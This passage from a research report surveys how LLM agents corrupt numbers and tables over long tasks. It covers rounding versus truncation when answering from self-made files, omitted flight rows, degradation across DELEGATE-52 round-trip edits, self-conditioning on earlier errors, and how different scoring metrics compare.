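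Even with the report pasted in, GPT-5.1 computed the right value in only about half of its runs, so most of its wrong answers came from running the wrong simulation. A person with eight years of PHREEQC experience had the same difficulty. On a sample of 75 questions, this expert answered 60 correctly and 2 wrongly, and declined the other 13 because the simulation matched none of the options or the question seemed to lack information.

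### Answering from a different file

If the input asks for it, PHREEQC also writes selected quantities to a second file, which gives the same values as the report but with more digits. When the harness saved the report instead of pasting it, the three GPT models often did not open the report and answered from a second file they had defined themselves. Zhang and colleagues call this evidence substitution.

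In one run, GPT-5.1 had to give the pH of pure water after a little sulphuric acid was added. The options were 2.750, 2.751, 2.748 and 2.745. The agent set up the simulation correctly and asked for a second file containing the pH. The harness returned a list of sections that pointed to the right part of the report, where line 120 gave the pH as 2.751. The agent opened the second file instead, found 2.75065, and chose 2.750.

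Rounding 2.75065 to three decimals gives 2.751, because the next digit is 6, while truncating it gives 2.750. The agent had computed the right value and seen it, so this run failed only at the final stage. In another run, a model wrote that 2.75065 "rounds to 2.750", naming the correct operation but not carrying it out.

An agent could make the same mistake with the shop's figures. Average monthly refunds are 748.579..., which is 748.58 to the nearest cent but 748.57 if the agent cuts off the remaining digits. A one-cent error rarely matters, but cutting a growth rate of 4.9 per cent to 4 per cent might.

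The next table covers runs with a saved report. Its last column counts cases in which the agent saw a value that gives the right option when rounded but a wrong one when truncated.

| Model | Never opened the report | Read its own file | Chose the cut-off value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 53.0% | 67.5% | 19 of 27 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 86.7% | 26 of 35 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.8% | 61.0% | 15 of 31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.5% | 62.9% | 1 of 35 |

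Sonnet read its own files about as often as GPT-5.4 did, and it usually opened the report too. It still almost never truncated a number that should have been rounded up, so the extra digits don't cause errors in every model.

The GPT models seem to have matched digits instead of rounding. They chose the truncated value in 72 per cent of cases when it was identical to the beginning of the longer number, as 2.750 is to 2.75065, but in only 39 per cent when the two numbers were in different notations. The two percentages come from different questions, however. Tokenization may contribute, though this is only a guess. If a model groups digits in threes from the left, 2.75065 and 2.750 both contain the token 750, while 2.751 does not.

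Agents also missed values they had computed because they used their own files. GPT-5.1 did this 17 times, and in 14 of those cases it had not opened the report. Its own file usually contained a different quantity, such as the logarithm of a chemical activity, and it answered from that. Correct rounding could not have fixed these errors. If every cut-off answer counted as correct, GPT-5.2's loss from the saved report would shrink from 8.4 to 2.8 points, but GPT-5.1's would shrink only from 10.8 to 8.5.

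Options that differ in the last digit make cutting off digits unusually harmful, and they might even encourage agents to look for more precise numbers, so the researchers also gave GPT-5.4 the test without options. It still left the report unopened on 97 of 145 questions, and 87 of those 97 answers had more digits than the report prints, so the choice of file did not depend on the options. The scoring for this version accepted any number close enough to the right one. The agent got 57 per cent right without opening the report and 65 per cent right after opening it, a small difference for samples of this size. Evidence substitution may therefore do little harm where an approximate answer is enough.

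### Repeating the test with the simulation fixed

Agents write a different input file in each run, so a comparison of separate runs mixes differences in how the report is delivered with differences in the simulation. The tool descriptions also differed. Agents with pasted reports were instructed to open files only if necessary, while agents with saved reports were instructed to open files to see the results. To remove both differences, Zhang and colleagues stopped each GPT-5.2 run with pasted reports just after its first successful simulation, then continued it both with the report pasted in and with the report saved to a file. The agent had the same history, files and instructions in both versions and could not run the simulator again.

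They continued each of 131 such starting points three times per version. GPT-5.2 answered correctly in 280 of 393 continuations (71.2 per cent) with the pasted report and 243 of 393 (61.8 per cent) with the saved one, a drop of 9.4 points (95 per cent confidence interval 4.6 to 14.5). Because the simulation was identical in both versions, the drop must come from how the agent received and used the result.

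The loss in accuracy was just as large for the 115 reports that were short enough to paste in full, so it doesn't depend on very long outputs. On the 84 questions for which the report definitely contained the right value, accuracy fell from 93.7 to 83.7 per cent.

This changes the explanation some of the same researchers gave in July. In *PHREEQC-MCQ-200*, Zhang, Qomi and colleagues (2026) found similar losses for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and concluded that these models could not reliably navigate a long report. But when the researchers later read 30 losses by hand, only one involved opening the wrong section, and the models had often not opened the report at all.

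### Naming the file or explaining how to round

To test whether the agents were using the wrong file or just rounding badly, Zhang and colleagues tried a separate instruction for each problem. In the first, they told the agent that the report held the authoritative values and that it should copy them exactly as printed, and they warned that unrounded values in other files could match a wrong option. In the second, they explained how to round to the precision of the options and told the agent not to cut off digits, but they didn't name a file.

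| Model | Instruction | Never opened the report | Chose the cut-off value | Correct, if seen | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | None | 48.7% | 3 of 5 | 89.3% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | How to round | 45.9% | 14 of 19 | 81.8% | 56.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | Which file to use | 1.6% | no cases | 99.2% | 61.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | None | 57.0% | 11 of 15 | 83.5% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | How to round | 55.1% | 17 of 25 | 81.5% | 59.5% |
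| GPT-5.2 | Which file to use | 0% | no cases | 98.8% | 66.8% |

Naming the file led the agents to open the report almost every time, and when they saw the right value, they answered correctly in about 99 per cent of runs. The rounding instruction made no clear difference. Despite the explicit warning, the agents still cut off digits in about 70 per cent of the cases where doing so mattered.

The effect on overall accuracy is less certain. GPT-5.2 scored 63.3 per cent in the run without an instruction, but it averaged 58.0 per cent in three earlier runs under almost the same conditions, so the further gain of 3.5 points in the table could be chance. Compared with all the runs without an instruction, naming the file raised accuracy by 7.9 points for GPT-5.2 and 6.3 for GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 still scored about five points lower than it did with pasted reports, mostly for reasons other than the final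 stage.

GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 still rounded unreliably when they had the report. In 12 runs, one of them saw both the correctly rounded value and a longer version that was open to the same mistake, and it answered correctly in only 3. Sonnet answered correctly in 32 of 33 such runs. The instruction seems to have worked by keeping the agents away from the longer numbers, which they continued to mishandle.

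Pasting in reports that fitted within the limit and saving only the longer ones had a similar effect, without any instruction about files. GPT-5.2 reached 67.9 per cent this way and GPT-5.1 reached 61.8 per cent. This method is easier to apply to other tools because the developer doesn't need to know which file is authoritative. But Zhang and colleagues tested only one wording of each instruction, so a better rounding instruction might still help.

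### Models with no net loss

Across all runs, saving the report lowered GPT-5.1's score by 11.3 points and GPT-5.2's by 7.9 points, although the GPT-5.2 result was not statistically significant after correction for testing five models. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 showed no detectable net loss, with scores changing by less than one point.

The small change in GPT-5.4's score hides its difficulty with saved reports. It left the report unopened in about four runs out of ten and cut off digits in about half of the cases where this mattered. But it computed the right value more often when the harness saved the report, which roughly made up for the loss. When told which file to use, it kept this advantage and reached 81.6 per cent, about eight points more than with either form of delivery alone.

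Gemini 3 Flash fell the most of the five models, from 50.0 to 27.8 per cent, but for a different reason. With saved reports, it used all 24 steps without giving an answer on 80 of the 158 questions. More than 90 per cent of its readable answers were right with either form of delivery.

None of these is a leading model as of December 2026. The Claude models ran without extended thinking and the GPT models without a setting for reasoning effort, so the results don't show whether more reasoning would lead agents to open the report or round correctly.

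### Rewriting a list of flights

PHREEQC questions require a single value, but agents often have to reproduce a whole table. Hoang's *Structured Hallucination in Tool-Using Agents*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, measured how accurately an AI travel agent in commercial use did this. The model received a list of flights from a real search and a fixed instruction to present the list to the user. It did not have to interpret a request or choose between flights, so the test isolates errors made in rewriting the list.

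The 200 trials consisted of 50 searches under each of four conditions. In three conditions, the model wrote out the flights as a Markdown table, as a block of JSON (a common text format for structured data), or as JSON that the model provider's software forced into a fixed structure. In the fourth, the data went straight to the user without passing through the model, and every value arrived intact.

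When the model rewrote the data, it corrupted between 11 and 13 per cent of cells, with almost no difference between the three formats. Even the fixed structure didn't prevent these errors, because it only ensures that a departure time, for example, is in the right place, not that the time is correct.

The formats did differ on the largest lists. The fixed structure handled them but took 1.5 times as long. Output in the other formats either lost rows without warning or stopped when it reached a streaming limit.

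### What counts as a corrupted cell

Hoang counts wrong times, abbreviated names and missing rows as corruption. The score drops for an abbreviated airline name, which may be harmless to a traveller, as well as for a wrong departure time, which could cause a missed flight.

Missing rows have a much larger effect because of how the scoring works. Hoang (2026) explains the rule and uses it again in a November follow-up, *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count*. An output with the right number of rows is scored by the share of its fields that match the source, but one with the wrong number scores zero, even if every value in the remaining rows is correct. The rule is this strict because a traveller cannot book a flight they never see.

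A corruption rate of 12 per cent can therefore occur even if the model copied every value it included correctly. If it copied 44 of the 50 lists perfectly and left one flight out of each of the other six, the average score would be 0.88, which is 12 per cent corruption. The actual errors could be anything from omissions like these to wrong values scattered across all the lists. Hoang also found that the rule can be too lenient, because an output with the right number of rows can get a perfect score even if some of them are the wrong flights.

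The follow-up tested a system run by Hoang's employer, AwardWise, which finds flights that travellers can book with loyalty points. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash received the first 5, 10, 25, 50 or 100 flights from the same list and had to show only the afternoon departures. Hoang ran each size three times on each of six routes. The model produced a fully correct table in 15 of 18 runs with 5 flights, 13 with 10, 8 with 25, 7 with 50 and 1 with 100.

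When the model only had to choose the filter and ordinary software produced the table, all the results were correct, which shows that it understood the request. On one route, 42 of the 100 flights left in the afternoon, but when the model wrote the list itself, it included only 20, 30 and 34 in its three runs. A fixed limit on output length probably doesn't explain the missing flights, because it would have stopped the list at about the same point each time.

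Hoang checked 99 failed answers from a related test of table size, and in 96 of them nearly every value in the listed rows was correct. The model had listed the wrong set of flights, usually by omitting some. Comparing each listed flight with the source would not reveal these omissions. The model invented flights only when a search had failed and the table the user was asking about was missing from its context.

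Changed values were rarer, appearing in 25 of 943 answers. In these, the model altered flight numbers in otherwise real rows, for instance writing BR68 instead of BR62 for the last leg of a journey. Most of these answers involved large tables, and one had 24 altered rows out of 103.

Models varied widely in how many rows they could handle. The test used a single list cut to different lengths, with six runs per length. GPT-4o mini failed with fewer than 10 rows, Claude Haiku 4.5 broke down between 10 and 25, and Gemini 2.5 Flash broke down between 50 and 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro made no errors with up to 25 rows and was right in half of its runs with all 198. All four models date from 2025 or earlier. The stronger ones handled longer tables, so the leading models of late 2026 can probably handle more rows, but these results don't show how many.

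The models also failed in different ways. GPT-4o mini often produced broken JSON or left out required fields, both of which software can detect. Claude Haiku sometimes left out the table. In 29 runs, it wrote a correct summary, such as "Found 48 award flights", but included no flights.

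## Errors that accumulate over repeated steps

In multi-step jobs, such as the shop owner's series of changes to the sales table, each step uses the output of the previous one, so an early error can do harm later in two ways.

An error can pass from one step to the next through a saved file. If the agent saves June's revenue as 23018.60 instead of 23081.60, every later step starts from the wrong figure, even if a different agent carries it out in a new session and copies every number correctly.

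Errors can also accumulate through the context, which includes the model's own earlier answers. The model may repeat a wrong total it gave an hour ago, even though the file is correct. A history full of mistakes might also make new ones more likely.

### Splitting a ledger and merging it again

Measuring damage to a file normally requires a correct version to compare it with after every edit, and writing those versions by hand takes a lot of work. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, avoid this by pairing each edit with its inverse. One of their documents is an accounting ledger from Hack Club, a non-profit organization. The model is first instructed to split the ledger into a separate file for each expense category, and then to merge the files back into one in chronological order. A model that does both correctly ends up with the original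 ledger, so a program can compare the result with the original, and nobody has to prepare correct versions of the split files. Other pairs for the same ledger convert the amounts to euros and back, or rewrite the ledger in the format of another accounting program and then restore it.

Such a pair of edits is called a round trip. The test, DELEGATE-52, chains ten round trips, so a model makes 20 edits, each starting from the files the previous edit left behind. It covers 52 professional domains, from accounting to music notation, with 310 sets of real documents. The main document in each set has 2,000 to 5,000 tokens. By default, the model also receives 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related documents that it doesn't need. For the ledger, these include a chart of accounts and the organization's reimbursement policy.

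For each domain, a program breaks the document into its parts and scores how well they match the original, from 0 to 100. In a recipe, changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score, but writing 200 g as 0.2 kg does not. General-purpose measures of text similarity often miss such differences. The parts have different weights, so a score of 75 does not mean that a quarter of the numbers are wrong.

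Round trips can hide errors. If an agent converts the shop's revenue to euros at the wrong rate and converts it back at the same rate, the original figures return and the score is perfect. A model that ignored both instructions would also score 100. To check for this, Laban and colleagues had GPT-5.4 review 12,409 edits. It judged that the models had attempted at least part of the instruction in 93.8 per cent of cases, but only part of it in 16.7 per cent. A partial edit is easier to undo, so the scores may be a little too high.

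The scores could also be too low, because even a perfect model would lose points on a pair that is not fully reversible. Laban and colleagues tested all 2,125 pairs on two models and had a language model diagnose those on which both did badly. They then rewrote or deleted the faulty pairs, though some may remain.

### Nineteen models after 20 edits

The results, published in April 2026, cover 19 models. The table shows the average scores of eight of them, with no tools.

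| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 74.4 | 66.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 88.9 | 62.2 | 49.5 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

The three best models lost about 25 per cent on average, and the average loss across all 19 was about 50 per cent. Newer models did much better than older ones. GPT-5.4, released 16 months after the tested version of GPT-4o, kept almost five times as much. All 19 models are older than the leading models of December 2026.

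For each edit, the model started a new session with the current files and one instruction, but none of the earlier conversation. Errors could therefore reach later steps only through the files, and a growing conversation cannot explain the loss. In the worst round trips, those that scored below 20, about 8 per cent of the edits had become impossible because earlier errors had damaged or removed what the instruction referred to.

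However, the fresh sessions don't completely rule out an effect on the model's reliability. Each session still has the damaged ledger in its context, and inconsistent entries might cause new errors that a clean ledger would not.

### Ledgers, databases and spreadsheets

Results for one kind of document don't reliably predict results for another. Laban and colleagues consider a model ready for delegated work in a domain if it still scores at least 98 after 20 edits. Python code is the only domain where most models (17 of 19) met this threshold, and Gemini 3.1 Pro met it in 11 of the 52 domains. Laban and colleagues list databases among the domains where models do better, and earnings statements among those where they do worse. The database documents seem to be schemas, which define tables in a form close to program code, so this result is weak evidence of how well models handle rows of data.

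Accounting belongs to the structured records group of domains, which averaged 91.5 in single round trips with GPT-5.2. The code and configuration group, which includes spreadsheets, averaged 95.6, and science and engineering documents scored highest, at 97.3. Documents with a larger share of numbers lost slightly less, as did those with more repeated phrases, so numbers themselves don't seem to be the problem. The result for repeated phrases is consistent with the trouble models have with long runs of identical symbols, because the values between recurring field names still differ.

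GPT-5.2 also tended to score lower on edits that involved splitting and merging or sorting items into classes, like the ledger example, than on edits that changed text locally, but the correlations were very weak, at about −0.08.

An experiment on document size by Laban and colleagues gives the closest figures for tabular data. They took one long document from each of five domains where documents are lists of entries: accounting, spreadsheets, calendars, playlists and satellite data. They removed entries to make shorter versions and asked GPT-5.4 to make the same edits at every length, without any irrelevant documents.

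| Document size | After 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 97.3 | 95.9 | 91.4 |
| 2,000 tokens | 98.4 | 91.9 | 89.9 |
| 4,000 tokens | 94.1 | 83.1 | 79.0 |
| 6,000 tokens | 98.7 | 84.0 | 72.3 |
| 8,000 tokens | 94.1 | 74.2 | 67.4 |
| 10,000 tokens | 90.1 | 72.2 | 59.9 |

After two edits, document length makes little consistent difference. After 20, the longest documents have lost 40 points and the shortest fewer than 9. The q^N model predicts no such difference, so each entry seems more prone to error in a longer document, as entries were in longer lists in the transcription test by Haque and colleagues.

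With only five documents at each size, a single bad edit can move the average. The score for the shortest documents fell from 95.4 to 91.8 between the 14th and 16th edits, which could be due to one document losing 18 points while the other four didn't change. The shop's table is shorter than any of these documents, so it would probably do better, but the result for 1,000 tokens shows that small files can also be corrupted.

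Irrelevant documents had a smaller effect, which also grew with the number of edits. Without them, GPT-5.4 scored 0.4 points higher after two edits and 6.3 points higher after 20. The four models in this comparison scored about 3 to 8 points higher without them after 20 edits.

### Few but large losses

GPT-5.4 kept 94.3 per cent of a document after one round trip and 71.5 per cent after ten. If it had lost the same share in every round trip, it would have kept 0.943^10, or about 56 per cent, after ten. The other models in the next table also did better than this calculation predicts. The table's last two columns cover large failures, which Laban and colleagues define as a drop in score of at least 10 points in a single round trip.

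| Model | Predicted after 20 edits | Observed | Runs with a large failure | Share of loss from large failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.2 | 80.9 | 38.1% | 86.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.0 | 73.1 | 49.7% | 86.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.6 | 71.5 | 55.2% | 80.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 39.4 | 64.1 | 61.3% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5 | 41.1 | 48.3 | 71.5% | 92.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 30.8 | 49.5 | 79.5% | 86.6% |

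The prediction also gets the order wrong. It puts GPT-5 slightly ahead of Kimi K2.5, but Kimi finished almost 16 points ahead.

The gap between measured scores and those expected from steady compounding grows over longer runs. Laban and colleagues extended the test to 100 edits for four models. GPT-5.4 still scored 58.7 at the end, whereas steady compounding would have reduced its score to about 5. Its score was still falling, but much more slowly than at the start.

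Part of the reason is probably that some documents are much harder than others. Suppose half of them lose nothing and the other half lose 11.4 per cent in every round trip. The average after one round trip is 94.3, as for GPT-5.4. After ten it is 65, because half of the documents are still intact, whereas it would be 56 if every document lost the same 5.7 per cent each time. If the same initial loss falls on only a quarter of the documents, the final average is about 77.

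The main test may also understate the damage because it repeats edits. Most sets of documents had fewer than ten pairs of edits, so later round trips reused earlier ones. In a separate comparison, GPT-5.4 scored 66.9 after ten round trips that cycled through the available edits, but 87.1 when it repeated the same edit all ten times. The difference for the three other models was about 18 to 23 points. An edit seems to do most of its damage the first time, so a real job that keeps requiring new kinds of edits could damage documents more.

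Because of large failures, the smooth averages don't describe what happens to a typical file. GPT-5.4 lost an average of 26.4 points per run to large failures, but only 55.2 per cent of its runs had one, so those runs lost about 48 points each. In many of the other runs, the file stayed close to the original. The better models had large failures later and less often, but they were not noticeably better at avoiding small errors.

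An early check is less reassuring for someone who delegates a ledger, because the file may be almost perfect after the first few edits and then lose a whole category in the next one. A check after every edit would catch such a loss while the previous version is still good enough to restore.

The type of error also depends on the model. In 38 of the domains, a program could count the main elements, such as ledger entries, before and after a round trip. Laban and colleagues treat a fall in the count as deletion and the rest of the loss as corruption. Deletion made up 70 to 73 per cent of the loss for GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but only 22 to 27 per cent for the two Claude models. Counting rows would therefore miss most of the damage done by the stronger Claude models. Some of what Laban and colleagues call corruption may be what this report calls invention or omission, because a ledger that lost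 ten entries and gained ten invented ones would have the same count.

### Tools that did not help

In the main test, the model had to write out every edited file in full, which exposes all of the file's values to copying errors. Laban and colleagues repeated the test with four GPT models in a simple harness that let the models read, write and delete files and run Python. They expected that tools could reduce the damage, but scores were about 6 points lower on average with the tools than without them.

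| Model | No tools, after 2 edits | Tools, after 2 edits | No tools, after 20 | Tools, after 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 89.2 | 71.5 | 68.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 90.7 | 66.1 | 63.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 90.8 | 83.2 | 60.5 | 52.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 88.9 | 84.4 | 49.5 | 40.4 |

For the three GPT-5 models, most or all of the gap between working with and without tools appeared in the first round trip. After that, they lost about as much with tools as without. Using tools also made them process two to three times as much input, even though they could skip the irrelevant documents and mostly did.

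This result is limited evidence against scripts, because the averages don't separate scripted edits from those the agent typed itself. The harness had no tool for changing part of a file, so an agent had to either write a Python program to make the change or retype the whole file, and it often retyped the file. GPT-4.1 relied on code alone in 10 per cent of edits and GPT-5.4 in 45 per cent.

Laban and colleagues argue that their edits require understanding the text and that a short program could not do them. This is plausible for sorting vaguely described expenses into categories, but less plausible for converting amounts to euros, which a script could do without changing anything else in the ledger.

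### Microsoft's clarification and newer models

All three researchers work at Microsoft, which published a clarification after the paper was discussed. *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test, not a measure of whether AI systems complete tasks or satisfy users. It puts the loss for strong models at roughly 19 to 34 per cent, which matches the five best in the paper, and the average loss for Python at less than 1 per cent. It also warns that the simplified harness does not represent commercial systems built for particular work, which can limit the damage with checks, specialized tools and human oversight.

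The objection to the harness is reasonable, given how often the models had to retype whole files. But the note contains no measurements of a commercial system on the same edits, so it is unknown how much better one would do. The low loss for Python suggests that good results are possible for some kinds of file, but it doesn't show that the same methods would work for a ledger, because a missing payment doesn't trigger an error the way a missing bracket usually does in a program.

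Checks can also introduce errors. *When Jev Helps and Hurts* (November 2026) tested the effect of adding a separate checking component, called Jev, to agents working on SpreadsheetBench, a set of spreadsheet tasks. The added check raised the success rate of GPT-5.4 mini from 60.0 to 66.4 per cent, but lowered that of the much newer GPT-6.1 Sol from 87.9 to 81.1 per cent and also lowered the rates of the four other models compared. In one task, GPT-6.1 Sol correctly left some cells blank, Jev rejected the result, and the model then filled the cells with the word "Keep". The value of a verification loop therefore depends on how often the check is right.

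The closest evidence on repeated edits by newer models comes from audio and video editing. In *AVCodeEdit* (2026), also from November, GPT-6.1 Sol and two smaller models wrote code to make three rounds of changes to each of 50 projects within a single session. Checks recorded whether material that should have stayed the same had done so. By the third round, between 88 and 92 per cent of the checks that had passed at first still passed. Newer models evidently still damage unrelated content, but the study did not test tables, and its three rounds in one session cannot separate errors in the project files from errors in the conversation.

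### Answers based on a history of mistakes

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested models in a conversation with no file to damage, the reverse of DELEGATE-52. They gave the models a dictionary that assigned whole numbers from −99 to 99 to five-letter words. On every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and stated the new total. Adding up the shop's revenue month by month would involve the same lookup and addition, with larger numbers.

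The first experiments used models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, which answered without writing out reasoning. All except the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. A model that was 99 per cent accurate on every turn would still have half of its runs free of errors after about 69 turns. But even the best model, with 32 billion parameters, had fewer than half of its runs free of errors within 15 turns.

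Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its own previous total, even when that total was already wrong. An early error therefore did not count again on later turns, so the drop in accuracy means the models were making new mistakes more often as the conversation went on.

That could happen because the context was getting longer or because it contained more mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format and chose how many were wrong. They then measured accuracy on the 100th turn, so the length of the history stayed the same and only its correctness changed.

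Both explanations were partly right. When the history contained no errors, the smaller models were less accurate on turn 100 than on turn 1, while models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, stayed close to perfect. But when the researchers put errors into the history, the large models became less accurate too, and their accuracy fell further as more errors were added. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest it happens because models learn to predict likely text, and a conversation full of wrong sums is most likely to continue with another one.

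Reasoning before each answer removed the effect in the Qwen3 models trained to do so. Their accuracy on turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their written reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. Ordinary models asked to write out their steps still became less accurate as errors in the history increased.

The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 also stayed accurate for longer when the researchers kept only the most recent turns in its context. This works for a running total because the latest turn contains everything needed for the next one. But an agent cleaning a ledger may need an instruction or a figure from much earlier, which a harness that deletes old turns could remove.

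Telling the models to recheck their previous total before each turn helped less. It improved Gemma's early answers, but the extra text filled the context window sooner, and accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.

Some evidence suggests that real agents behave similarly. Sinha and colleagues read logs of failed runs that other researchers had annotated, and estimated that 20 to 48 per cent of the failures, depending on the test, resembled self-conditioning. For instance, an agent might misjudge its progress because of an earlier error and then repeat the same useless search. This estimate is much weaker evidence than the controlled experiment because it relies on the researchers' judgement of annotations. The experiment used models from 2025, and the effect may be small in current agents that reason before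 they act.

### A wrong counter in a 400-step ledger

A model can also carry a wrong value forward without getting worse at the work itself. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) tested this with a small model, Qwen3-8B, running without reasoning. The model processed a ledger of 400 records, one per message. For each record, it had to number its answer, repeat a code, add two integers and copy a random token. If the code had appeared before, it had to report a duplicate instead.

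In 20 runs totaling 8,000 steps, the model never got the record number wrong. The task is easier than the one used by Sinha and colleagues, whose results seem to conflict with this one. This counter only goes up by one, while their running total needed a lookup and an addition on every turn.

Serval then changed the counter in one of the model's own answers, at around step 100, to a value 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong value and did not correct it. When every later message began with a reminder of the last correct number, the counter was right again within two steps in all 20 runs. The model evidently took the number from its previous answer instead of recounting the records. This is expected, because the task asked it to carry the number forward, but it shows how long a single wrong value can last. An agent that writes a wrong subtotal in its notes may continue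 from it in the same way.

Another of Serval's experiments bears on whether unrelated activity makes the next copy less reliable, which the shop example left open. Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before each message and changed nothing else. The model still had to write the counter once per step, but it now made counter errors in all 20 runs. On one of the two computers, 5,072 of 8,000 answers had the wrong number. A missed increment makes later counts wrong until something corrects it, so most of these answers probably repeat an earlier error. The sums and codes, which depend only on the current message, showed no clear change.

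At least for this model, text between two steps can damage a value even if the number of copies stays the same. This happened even when the text was useful. When Serval listed the codes that had already appeared, the model made fewer errors recognizing duplicates, but the counter failed in every run.

An exact reminder kept the irrelevant text from affecting the counter. The next table shows results from a further experiment with 20 runs of 200 steps per condition.

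| Text before each message | Runs with a counter error | Answers with a wrong counter |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant block | 15 of 20 | 37% |
| Irrelevant block and neutral sentence | 19 of 20 | 43% |
| Irrelevant block and correct number | 0 of 20 | 0% |
| Irrelevant block, correct number once after the first error | 15 of 20 | 21% |

The neutral sentence was as long as the reminder, so the added text alone does not explain why the reminder worked. Giving the correct number only once was unreliable. Of the 15 runs with an error, 8 recovered for at least five steps, and 4 of those later went wrong again. The reminder came from a program that always had the right answer. In practice, a harness could query the file for a count or a subtotal, but many intermediate results have no such source.

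The model got worse at recognizing duplicates even without any added text. It called a new record a duplicate in 1 of 3,860 cases during the first 200 steps and in 39 of 3,740 cases during the last 200. An agent removing duplicates from a list of orders would delete a real order each time it made this error. The model also missed more true duplicates when the first occurrence was far back. Serval tested a single family of small models on one artificial task, so the rates don't carry over to stronger agents.

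### Carrying four numbers through 196 tool calls

In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) tested a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, by asking it to compute an MD5 hash, a fixed-length fingerprint of a text. The calculation starts with four large whole numbers and changes them in 64 rounds. Each round depends on the one before, so a single wrong digit ruins the result.

Tools did all the arithmetic and always returned the right result for the values the model gave them. The model made three calls in each round, plus two at the start and two at the end, for 196 calls in a complete run. It had to pass the right numbers to each call and update the set of four numbers after each round. Most of this is copying, so a wrong final result shows that the model used a wrong number or made a mistake in the steps.

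On one company's servers, the model produced a hash in 34 of 105 runs, and 21 of those hashes (62 per cent) were correct. The other 71 runs included development runs that the researchers had stopped, as well as runs that got stuck in a loop or ended early. Counting all 105 runs, the success rate is 20 per cent. If the chance of error is constant, these two success rates correspond to about 99.8 and 99.2 per cent reliability per call. Even error rates this low lead to frequent failures in a job with hundreds of calls. On another company's servers, the same model produced only two hashes in 73 runs, both wrong.

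The model's most common new error was putting a number in the wrong position during the update at the end of each round, when three of the four numbers change position. This mistake is like entering July's shipping cost in the August row, and it made every later value wrong. The model also skipped rounds 40 to 47 in seven long runs, but never in a successful run.

In a further test, a second copy of the model did the arithmetic in place of the exact tools. It answered each call three times, and the harness used the majority result. When these runs failed, the cause was usually still the first copy losing track of the numbers, and correcting all the arithmetic did not make those runs succeed. Better calculation tools alone would therefore not make an agent reliable at a long job if it has to keep track of the intermediate results itself.

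Success depended heavily on whether the harness kept the model's earlier reasoning in the context. Without it, runs failed, usually within the first 12 to 24 calls. Putting the same text in the model's visible messages instead did not help, so the model may depend on the format it saw in training.

Removing old turns helped in Sinha and colleagues' running-total task, where the latest answer contained everything the model needed and the older turns added only length and mistakes. Removing old reasoning did severe harm in Pai and Xian's hash calculation, where the model apparently used that reasoning as working memory. A harness that trims the context could therefore make one agent more accurate and cause another to lose track of its calculation, even if both have the same tools and the same undamaged file.

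## Measuring numerical reliability

The error rates in the earlier sections are hard to compare because they come from different scoring rules, and the same output can do well under one rule and fail under another. Hoang gives zero to a table with a missing row, Laban and colleagues give partial credit for a damaged ledger, and Haque and colleagues ignore the order of the numbers.

### Scoring one faulty copy

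Suppose an agent's cleaned copy of sales.csv omits the April row and lists June's revenue as 23018.60 instead of 23081.60. The source has 48 values and the copy has 44, of which 43 are correct.

| Score | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cell accuracy | correct values / values in the source | 43/48 = 89.6% |
| Precision | correct values / values in the copy | 43/44 = 97.7% |
| Completeness | source values with an entry in the copy / values in the source | 44/48 = 91.7% |
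| Error in June's revenue | difference from the true value / true value | 63.00/23,081.60 = 0.27% |
| Error in the year's revenue | difference from the true total / true total | 19,703.80/264,852.15 = 7.4% |
| Share of runs with no error | perfect runs / all runs | 0 of 1 |

Precision is high because nearly everything in the copy is right, but it does not count missing values. If the agent had also invented a thirteenth month with four values, precision would drop to 43 out of 48, while cell accuracy and completeness would stay the same. The two error sizes also differ widely. The swapped digits barely affect the total, so almost all of the 7.4 per cent error comes from the missing row.

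The last score treats any error as a failure, so a copy with 47 of 48 cells correct fails even though it is 98 per cent accurate. Suppose one agent makes ten copies with one wrong cell in each, and another makes nine perfect copies and a tenth with ten wrong cells. Both get 470 of 480 cells right, or 97.9 per cent, but the first agent has no perfect runs and the second has 90 per cent. The second is much more useful to someone who needs an exact ledger, especially if a check can catch the bad copy.

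Scores with partial credit can be much higher than the share of fully correct answers. When Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote flight tables in Hoang's tests, it averaged 82.7 per cent with partial credit, but only 45.7 per cent of its answers were fully correct. When ordinary software delivered the tables, the figures were 98.2 and 92.3 per cent. The software's advantage was therefore 15.5 percentage points with partial credit and 46.6 when only fully correct answers counted.

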